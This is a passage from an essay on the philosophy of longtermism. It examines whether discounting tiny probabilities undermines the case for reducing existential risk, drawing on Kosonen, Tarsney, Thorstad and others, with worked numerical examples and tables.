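Discounting at any of these thresholds stops Bostrom's mugger, because once Pascal rounds 10⁻¹⁶ down to zero, no prize is large enough to tempt him. Monton's threshold, however, doesn't rule out paying Balfour's mugger or giving more than about five cents to AI safety. A threshold of one in a trillion would stop both muggers and still allow the $10,000 donation, but it would be hard to justify except by pointing to this result.

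Discounters also need to decide what counts as a single possibility. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. If we divide that risk evenly among the century's hours, each hour's risk is about 1 in 5 million. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the risk in each hour, and so ignore the whole 1 in 6 risk. Kosonen therefore prefers "tail discounting", on which we ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes of an option, up to some small total probability at each end. What we ignore then doesn't depend on how finely we divide the outcomes.

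### Whether discounting blocks longtermism

Kosonen thinks that longtermism still holds if we discount tiny probabilities, and also published this part of the thesis as *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023).

On Ord's estimates, existential risks are too likely to ignore, and even Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 1 in 1,000 for AI is above all three thresholds. By contrast, the risk of extinction from a large asteroid is only about 1 in 15 billion. Kosonen adds that tail discounting wouldn't exclude extinction even if it were very improbable, because extinction falls in the middle of the range of outcomes as long as there are reasonable chances of both better and worse futures. That is correct, but anyone who took up discounting to ignore remote dangers may conclude that tail discounting is the wrong version.

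Perhaps, then, we should ignore the chance of an enormous future. Kosonen leaves out space settlement and digital minds, and assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live 80 years. Shivani's $10,000 would save 2.5 lives if she spent it on bednets. Asteroid detection would do better only if humanity lasted another 600 million years in expectation, and pandemic prevention only if it lasted about 900,000. AI safety would need only 265 years, which requires an annual extinction risk of no more than 0.38 per cent. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century works out at 0.18 per cent a year, which is below that limit.

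So a vast future isn't necessary, but the result relies on the same guess as before about what $1 billion can do for AI safety. If the money were a thousand times less effective, humanity would have to last more than 180,000 years. Later dangers matter too, as Balfour's Pascal pointed out. Kosonen describes a model, examined by the philosopher David Thorstad, in which the risk is the same every century. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth one extra century, or about 14 billion lives. If the total risk is 1 in 6, Shivani's donation would be worth about eight lives, which is still more than 2.5 but hardly astronomical.

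The most troublesome objection for longtermists is that Shivani's donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether AI causes a catastrophe. The probability that her donation decides the matter is 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores that possibility, she should buy bednets instead.

Kosonen responds with a case in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Many people each control a defence system that has a tiny chance of stopping it and costs a little to use. If enough people try, one will probably succeed. But if each person ignores their tiny chance, nobody tries and everyone dies. To avoid this, people who discount tiny probabilities must consider what everyone could achieve together. By the same reasoning, Shivani should consider what all AI safety donors could achieve together. If discounters refuse to reason this way, Kosonen thinks their view is implausible anyway.

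This is a good argument against discounting each person's chance separately, but a weaker defence of longtermism. The asteroid defenders will probably succeed if they all try, whereas donors who spend $1 billion on AI safety still have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which Buffon would also ignore. Kosonen admits that it is unclear whose choices we should include. If the group is too small, its members may fail to cooperate with outsiders, such as future generations. If it includes everyone who will ever live, and perhaps aliens, we may hardly ever discount anything.

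### Votes and seatbelts

Longtermists who compare donations to seatbelts often mention voting too. A single vote almost never decides an election, but many people think it is worth casting because the result affects millions. If discounting tiny probabilities gives us a reason not to donate to AI safety, it seems to give us a reason not to vote or wear seatbelts either.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay from 2025, explains why wearing a seatbelt is a poor comparison for donating to reduce existential risk. If you ignored the risk of driving each mile, you would leave your seatbelt off for a whole 500-mile journey, even if you thought the journey was dangerous enough to wear one. It makes more sense to choose a policy for all your driving, and the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, which isn't tiny. But even over a lifetime, one person's donations have very little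 effect on existential risk.

Voting is a closer comparison, since most voters will never decide an election. But voting usually takes less than an hour. We also know that a candidate who gets enough votes wins, whereas nobody knows whether enough money would make AI safe.

The essay's author would let donors add their chances to other people's, so that a $10 donation counts as part of everything humanity spends on the problem. One reader replied that a typical donor has hardly any influence over what humanity spends. Another imagined eight billion people who each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of agony to avoid a trivial inconvenience, with the result that about 8,000 of them suffer. The author was inclined to call those 8,000 unlucky, but felt differently about a case where each person could accept the inconvenience to protect somebody else. It is hard to see why that difference should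 change which risks are small enough to ignore.

Even so, the author concludes that the main case for longtermism still holds, and that discounting mostly limits how small a reduction in risk it can justify pursuing. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, an expected value maximiser would choose a $4,000 project over bednets if it reduced existential risk by more than 1 in 10²⁴. A discounter would require a far larger reduction, even with a threshold as low as Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion.

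### Small probabilities and small differences

Tarsney argues that the debate has focused on the wrong kind of choice. Philosophers usually compare a sure thing with a tiny chance of a huge prize, whereas Shivani's donation would slightly raise an already substantial chance of survival.

Tarsney illustrates the difference with two choices. Here they are with his small number, ε, set at one in a million.

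| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 for certain | 1 |
| First choice, long shot | 1,000,000 with probability 0.000002; otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Second choice, safe | 1,000,001 with probability 0.499999; otherwise 1 | 500,000 |
| Second choice, long shot | 1,000,000 with probability 0.500001; otherwise 0 | 500,001 |

The long shot is better by 1 in both choices. In the first, it depends on a probability of two in a million. In the second, every outcome has a probability of almost exactly one half, and the long shot raises the probability of the big prize by only two in a million.

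If the second long shot is as fanatical as the first, as Tarsney suspects, the usual remedies for fanaticism fail for longtermism. Tail discounting ignores only extreme outcomes, so it has no effect on a decision about lowering the risk of extinction very slightly from 50 per cent. An upper limit on value may not help either. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is already likely to end up close to the limit, where saving one more life adds almost nothing. Someone who accepts the limit could then prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

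A thorough anti-fanatic therefore needs a more general rule, which says that some sure improvement is preferable to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the outcomes. Tarsney proves that this rule conflicts with three modest principles. The first, acyclicity, says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you don't prefer C to A, and the same goes for longer chains. The second, minimal dominance, says that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain. The third says that for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible.

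To see the conflict, imagine an anti-fanatic who always prefers saving one extra life for certain to a one-in-a-million shift in probability. She holds a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, and whichever is drawn, 1,000,001 people will live. Someone offers to add one life to every ticket if she gives up 1,000,001 lives on the first. She accepts, because the gain is certain and the loss affects only one ticket in a million. She accepts the same offer for each of the other tickets. By the end, every ticket has gained a million lives and lost 1,000,001. Although she preferred making each trade to refusing it, she has gone from saving 1,000,001 people for certain to saving 1,000,000 for certain.

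Tarsney regards acyclicity, the principle that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, as the only one an anti-fanatic could plausibly give up. The damage might be limited, since someone who ignores only differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than a quadrillion steps. But some forms of discounting produce much shorter cycles. Kosonen gives an example with an unrealistically high threshold of 2 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of AI catastrophe. Bednets save two lives. "Pure" AI safety work cuts the risk to 3 per cent, and "mixed" work cuts it to 4 per cent and saves one life. A donor who ignores differences below the threshold prefers pure work to bednets, bednets to mixed work, and mixed work to pure work. Lowering the threshold wouldn't prevent this if the stakes were high enough.

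Tarsney doesn't conclude that we must be fanatics. To get even a weak form of fanaticism from the lottery, he has to assume that a rational person can rank any two options, and he is inclined to reject that. He recommends incomplete preferences to people who dislike fanaticism. A donor choosing between a sure benefit and a tiny shift in the odds of an enormous one may then prefer neither, without regarding them as equally good.

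She could then give to bednets year after year without being irrational, and her neighbour could just as rationally give to AI safety. The only constraint is that once she picks one option over another, she must treat it from then on as at least as good. In the lottery, she can therefore accept 999,999 of the trades but must refuse the last, because it would leave her certain to save fewer people than she started with. Tarsney concedes that accepting so many trades might be unreasonable. His only argument for incomplete preferences over outright fanaticism is that fanaticism is so hard to believe.

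## How much of the case rests on tiny probabilities: Tarsney's model

A donor who refuses to act on tiny probabilities needs to know whether longtermism depends on them. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), builds two models that help answer this. The future could hold enormous value, but the further ahead we look, the less we can predict what our actions will do. Tarsney asks whether our influence fades faster than the future's potential value grows. If it does, we should base most of our choices on the near future.

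We have reason to doubt how much we can influence the far future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years out, and Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who successfully predicted events even centuries ahead. To test how much this matters, Tarsney assumes a moral theory that favours longtermism, utilitarianism combined with expected value, but mostly picks numbers that count against it.

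### What $1 million buys

A foundation has $1 million to spend. If it spends the money on public health in poor countries, it could save about 333 lives, at roughly $3,000 per life. That was the lowest cost in GiveWell's 2021 estimates, for vitamin A supplements. At 30 healthy years per life, the total is about 10,000 healthy years, which Tarsney counts as one unit of value. The foundation could instead reduce existential risk, say by paying for research on new pathogens. Tarsney ignores any good this would do in the next 1,000 years, so to be the better choice it has to produce more than one unit of value after that.

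It can do so only by making humanity more likely to survive the thousand years. Tarsney supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else until then, they would raise the probability of survival by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 years is 10¹⁶ hours, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them. If every hour helps equally, the money raises the probability of survival by

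p = 0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or one in 50 trillion. Tarsney considers this far too low, because early work should help more than late work, and the first efforts on a neglected problem usually achieve the most. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply 10⁻⁸ for the same money, which is 500,000 times as much.

Even if the money saves humanity, a later event may cancel the benefit. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. For example, a war might destroy civilization in the year 5000. The event can also be good. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, either by evolving on Earth or by arriving from space. After either kind of event, the foundation's choice makes no further predictable difference.

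The yearly rate of these events, *r*, matters more than any other number in the models, and nobody knows what it is. Tarsney is fairly confident that it's below one in 100, but can't rule out a rate as low as one in 10²⁰, partly because plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

In a 2022 critique of an earlier draft of Tarsney's paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that nullifying events begin only after the first 1,000 years, even though a sceptic doubts that we can plan for even 100. *p* already covers the first 1,000 years, because it is the change in the probability that humanity survives all of them. Most of the sceptic's doubt is therefore about *p*, and Tarsney's value for *p* comes from a guess about what all of humanity could achieve.

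### If humanity stays on Earth

Suppose that humanity never settles other star systems and produces the same value every year. Tarsney puts this at six billion healthy years, so *v* is 600,000 units. If nullifying events happen at a constant rate, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt), and the average wait for the first one is 1/r years. The expected benefit of reducing existential risk is therefore roughly

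p × v ÷ r = (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁵) ÷ r = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ r units.

This exceeds one only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks a rate that low is a lot to expect from a civilization around a single star. The chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth alone might exceed that threshold. Even perfect safety wouldn't help much, because Tarsney assumes that humanity's home becomes uninhabitable after 500 million years, which limits the benefit to six units.

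The threshold rises in proportion to both *p* and *v*, however. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk (p = 10⁻¹⁰) and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as it does today (v = 6 × 10⁷), then risk reduction wins as long as *r* is below

10⁻¹⁰ × 6 × 10⁷ = 0.006,

or about one event every 167 years. Greaves and MacAskill's 10⁻⁸ gives the same threshold with no growth at all, provided the reduction in this century's risk carries through to the end of the thousand years. Tarsney calls a rate below 0.006 entirely realistic. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of, by the astronomer Martin Rees, gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which works out at about 0.007 a year. So a longtermist who trusts the higher values of *p* needs neither space travel nor an unusually safe future. The only tiny probability left is *p* itself.

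### If humanity settles space

In Tarsney's other model, people start leaving for the stars in 1,000 years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. They occupy a steadily widening sphere, so the number of stars inside it grows with the cube of time. Tarsney supposes that an average star supports 300 million people, far fewer than the 10²⁵ digital minds that Bostrom's estimate allows.

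The value of the future now grows with t³ while the chance that the foundation's choice still matters shrinks with e^(−rt). The exponential always wins in the end, but if *r* is small this takes a very long time. Adding up t³ over a wait of about 1/r years gives something proportional to 1/r⁴, and with Tarsney's other numbers the expected benefit is about

3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ ÷ r⁴ units

while the settlers are still inside the Milky Way. Risk reduction wins if *r* is below about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one event every 7,400 years. Making these events ten times rarer then makes the benefit 10,000 times as large, until the settlers run out of nearby stars.

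The table shows what $1 million spent on reducing risk achieves in each model, with *p* at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same amount spent on public health achieves one unit.

| Chance of a nullifying event per year | Units if humanity stays on Earth | Units if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 47 million |
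| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all of the benefit arrives within the next one or two million years. Tarsney takes this as some reason for longtermists to think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

### What a small chance of a stable galaxy does

With these numbers, longtermism looks plausible if humanity settles space and weak if it doesn't. But nobody should be certain of one model or one value of *r*. Once we allow for all the possibilities, the few with enormous benefits can dominate the expected value.

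Suppose we think there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity will settle space. If it does, suppose there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that *r* is 10⁻⁶ or lower. At 10⁻⁶ the benefit is 47.4 million units, so this combination contributes at least

0.001 × 0.001 × 47,400,000 = 47.4 units.

That is 47 times as much as public health achieves. In all the other cases Tarsney sets *r* at 1 in 1,000, and together those cases add about 0.00001 units. If he also allows a one-in-a-million chance that settlers fill space with digital minds at Bostrom's density, the total rises to about 160 billion units. One referee suggested that the chance of such a future could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that's overconfident, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence. But he admits that his own minimum probabilities are partly subjective.

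The calculation also depends on settled space being good on average. Friedman and colleagues point out that settlers might spread factory farming or run computers full of suffering minds. On Tarsney's scale, an ordinary settled star is worth 30,000 units a year, while a star surrounded by suffering digital minds could be worth −10²⁰. The suffering star would outweigh the ordinary one even if it were a quadrillion times less likely. Friedman and colleagues don't think this changes the paper's result, and they note that such futures would give longtermists another thing to prevent. That supports longtermism in general, but someone who expected the bad futures to dominate would have no reason to prevent extinction.

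### How much one would have to ignore

Tarsney is uneasy that the argument succeeds this way. The 47 units depend on a one-in-a-million possibility, and even if that possibility is real, the foundation's money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ probability of securing it. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is lower than the probability Pascal gives the mugger's promise in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging".

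Friedman and colleagues add that someone who accepts such odds has no obvious reason to ignore payoffs even larger than settling galaxies. A mugger's promise of more happy lives than the stars could ever support would soon outweigh anything in the models. Tarsney excludes such possibilities by assuming, for instance, that nobody can travel faster than light or survive forever. He acknowledges that including them would strengthen both the expected value case and the worry about fanaticism.

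Tarsney uses a form of tail discounting to measure how far a choice depends on tiny probabilities. He asks how much probability we have to cut off both ends of the distribution before the other option looks at least as good. If a tiny amount is enough, the choice depends heavily on extreme outcomes.

He gives two rough answers for the foundation. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough to make public health the better choice. On optimistic ones, we might have to ignore 10⁻⁸ or more. The second answer sets *p* at 10⁻⁷, which follows from an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It also assumes that space settlement, fast travel, huge populations around each star and very rare nullifying events are each more likely than not. If each has a 60 per cent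 chance, for example,

10⁻⁷ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion falls between the two numbers, so a discounter who adopted it would have to settle these empirical questions before deciding. Tarsney warns against taking either number literally. He concludes that the case may depend on "plausible but non-obvious empirical claims or on a tolerance for Pascalian fanaticism".

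Both numbers treat the payoff as the difference the money makes, which is zero unless it saves humanity. Ranking whole futures instead gives a milder result. In the 47-unit example, a settled and stable galaxy has a probability of a little under one in a million whichever option the foundation picks, and the money makes it very slightly more likely. To stop those futures from deciding the matter, we would have to disregard a probability of roughly one in a few million, instead of 2 × 10⁻²⁰. This will not reassure a critic who objects to relying on small differences in probability, an objection that *Against Anti-Fanaticism* discusses.

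### Whether the danger passes

The optimistic answer holds only if future catastrophes are rare. Thorstad, whose constant-risk model Kosonen uses, argues in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that longtermists who think existential risk is high tend to undermine their own case unless they also think the risk will fall.

Call the risk in each century *x*, and count every century that humanity survives as equally valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by f × x. But survival is worth only 1/x centuries, counting this one, because the same danger returns in the next. The gain is

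f × x × 1/x = f centuries.

Halving this century's risk therefore adds half a century, whether the risk is high or low. But a project that reduces the risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk per century is higher. A reduction of one percentage point adds a full century if the risk is 1 in 100 per century, but only 0.06 of a century if it is 1 in 6.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will become very low if we survive it. If the risk per century falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 after this century, surviving gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries instead of six, so reducing the danger now is about 1,700 times as valuable. This reply depends on the perils ending soon. If they last another ten centuries, humanity has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving them, and most of the gain disappears.

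Tarsney's space settlers are worth 47 million units if the risk is about 10⁻⁶ per year, or 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad argues against the time-of-perils view, and Tarsney considers it plausible but highly speculative. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but might do little against engineered pathogens or a hostile superintelligence. The dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may well bring more.

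Tarsney's constant *r* is easier to defend than a constant risk starting now, because his models begin 1,000 years from now, when the worst of the risk may have passed. Uncertainty about *r* also makes the assumption easier to defend. If humanity survives for a very long time, that is evidence that the rate was low all along, so the risk we should expect declines even if the true rate never changes.

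Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need to believe in the time of perils, either. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century adds ten centuries to the value of surviving this one, which would otherwise be six centuries. But this argument again depends on an unlikely and very valuable future.

### When a long shot is required

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) proposes a weaker rule than maximising expected value, which is that we may choose any option that no other option "stochastically dominates". One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

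This seems to permit almost anything. Saving one life for certain gives a better chance of saving at least one, while a long shot gives a better chance of saving billions, so neither dominates. But people who care about the total value in the world also have to consider the value that already exists, and they have very little idea how much that is.

Suppose your uncertainty about this background value spans about a billion lives, and the target is near the middle of that range. Saving one life gets the world to the target only if it would otherwise fall short by less than one life, which has a probability of about one in a billion. A long shot with an astronomical payoff would make up any shortfall if it succeeded. The world would otherwise fall short about half the time, so a long shot with a one-in-a-million chance of success has about a one-in-two-million chance of getting the world to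 the target, which is 500 times as high as the chance from saving one life.

Tarsney proves that a long shot with the higher expected value can do better at every target, as long as your uncertainty is wide enough and extreme totals don't become unlikely too quickly. Roughly, you are required to take it only if its probability exceeds

the sure payoff ÷ the spread of your background uncertainty.

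For one life and a spread of a billion lives, the threshold probability is 10⁻⁹. Below that threshold, you may choose either option, however large the prize.

The foundation's sure payoff is 333 lives, so with the same spread its threshold is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, higher than either 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney argues that the real spread should be much larger than a billion lives. A spread of about 3 billion would be enough to require the foundation to reduce existential risk at p = 10⁻⁷, but at p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ the spread would have to be nearly 2 × 10¹⁶. In the *Synthese* paper, Tarsney concludes that our uncertainty is probably great enough for the requirement to hold, but calls cases like this one "borderline" because other reasonable estimates could reverse the result.

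It is odd that how a foundation must spend its money should depend on its ignorance about distant galaxies, and a wide spread also makes it harder to turn away muggers. Bostrom's Pascal valued his wallet at one happy day and gave the mugger a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. If he counts his happy days as part of the world's total value, he may keep the wallet under the formula only if his spread is below about 10¹⁶ happy days, or 500 billion lives at Balfour's 20,000 days each. With a spread between 3 billion and 500 billion lives, the foundation must reduce existential risk at p = 10⁻⁷ and Pascal may still keep his wallet. At p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ no such range exists, because any spread wide enough to bind the foundation would also require Pascal to hand over his wallet.

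Tarsney is willing to accept such results. Hardly any decision theorist thinks it is rational to choose a stochastically dominated option. So if a bet that looks fanatical dominates the safe choice in this way, he thinks that is a good argument for taking it.
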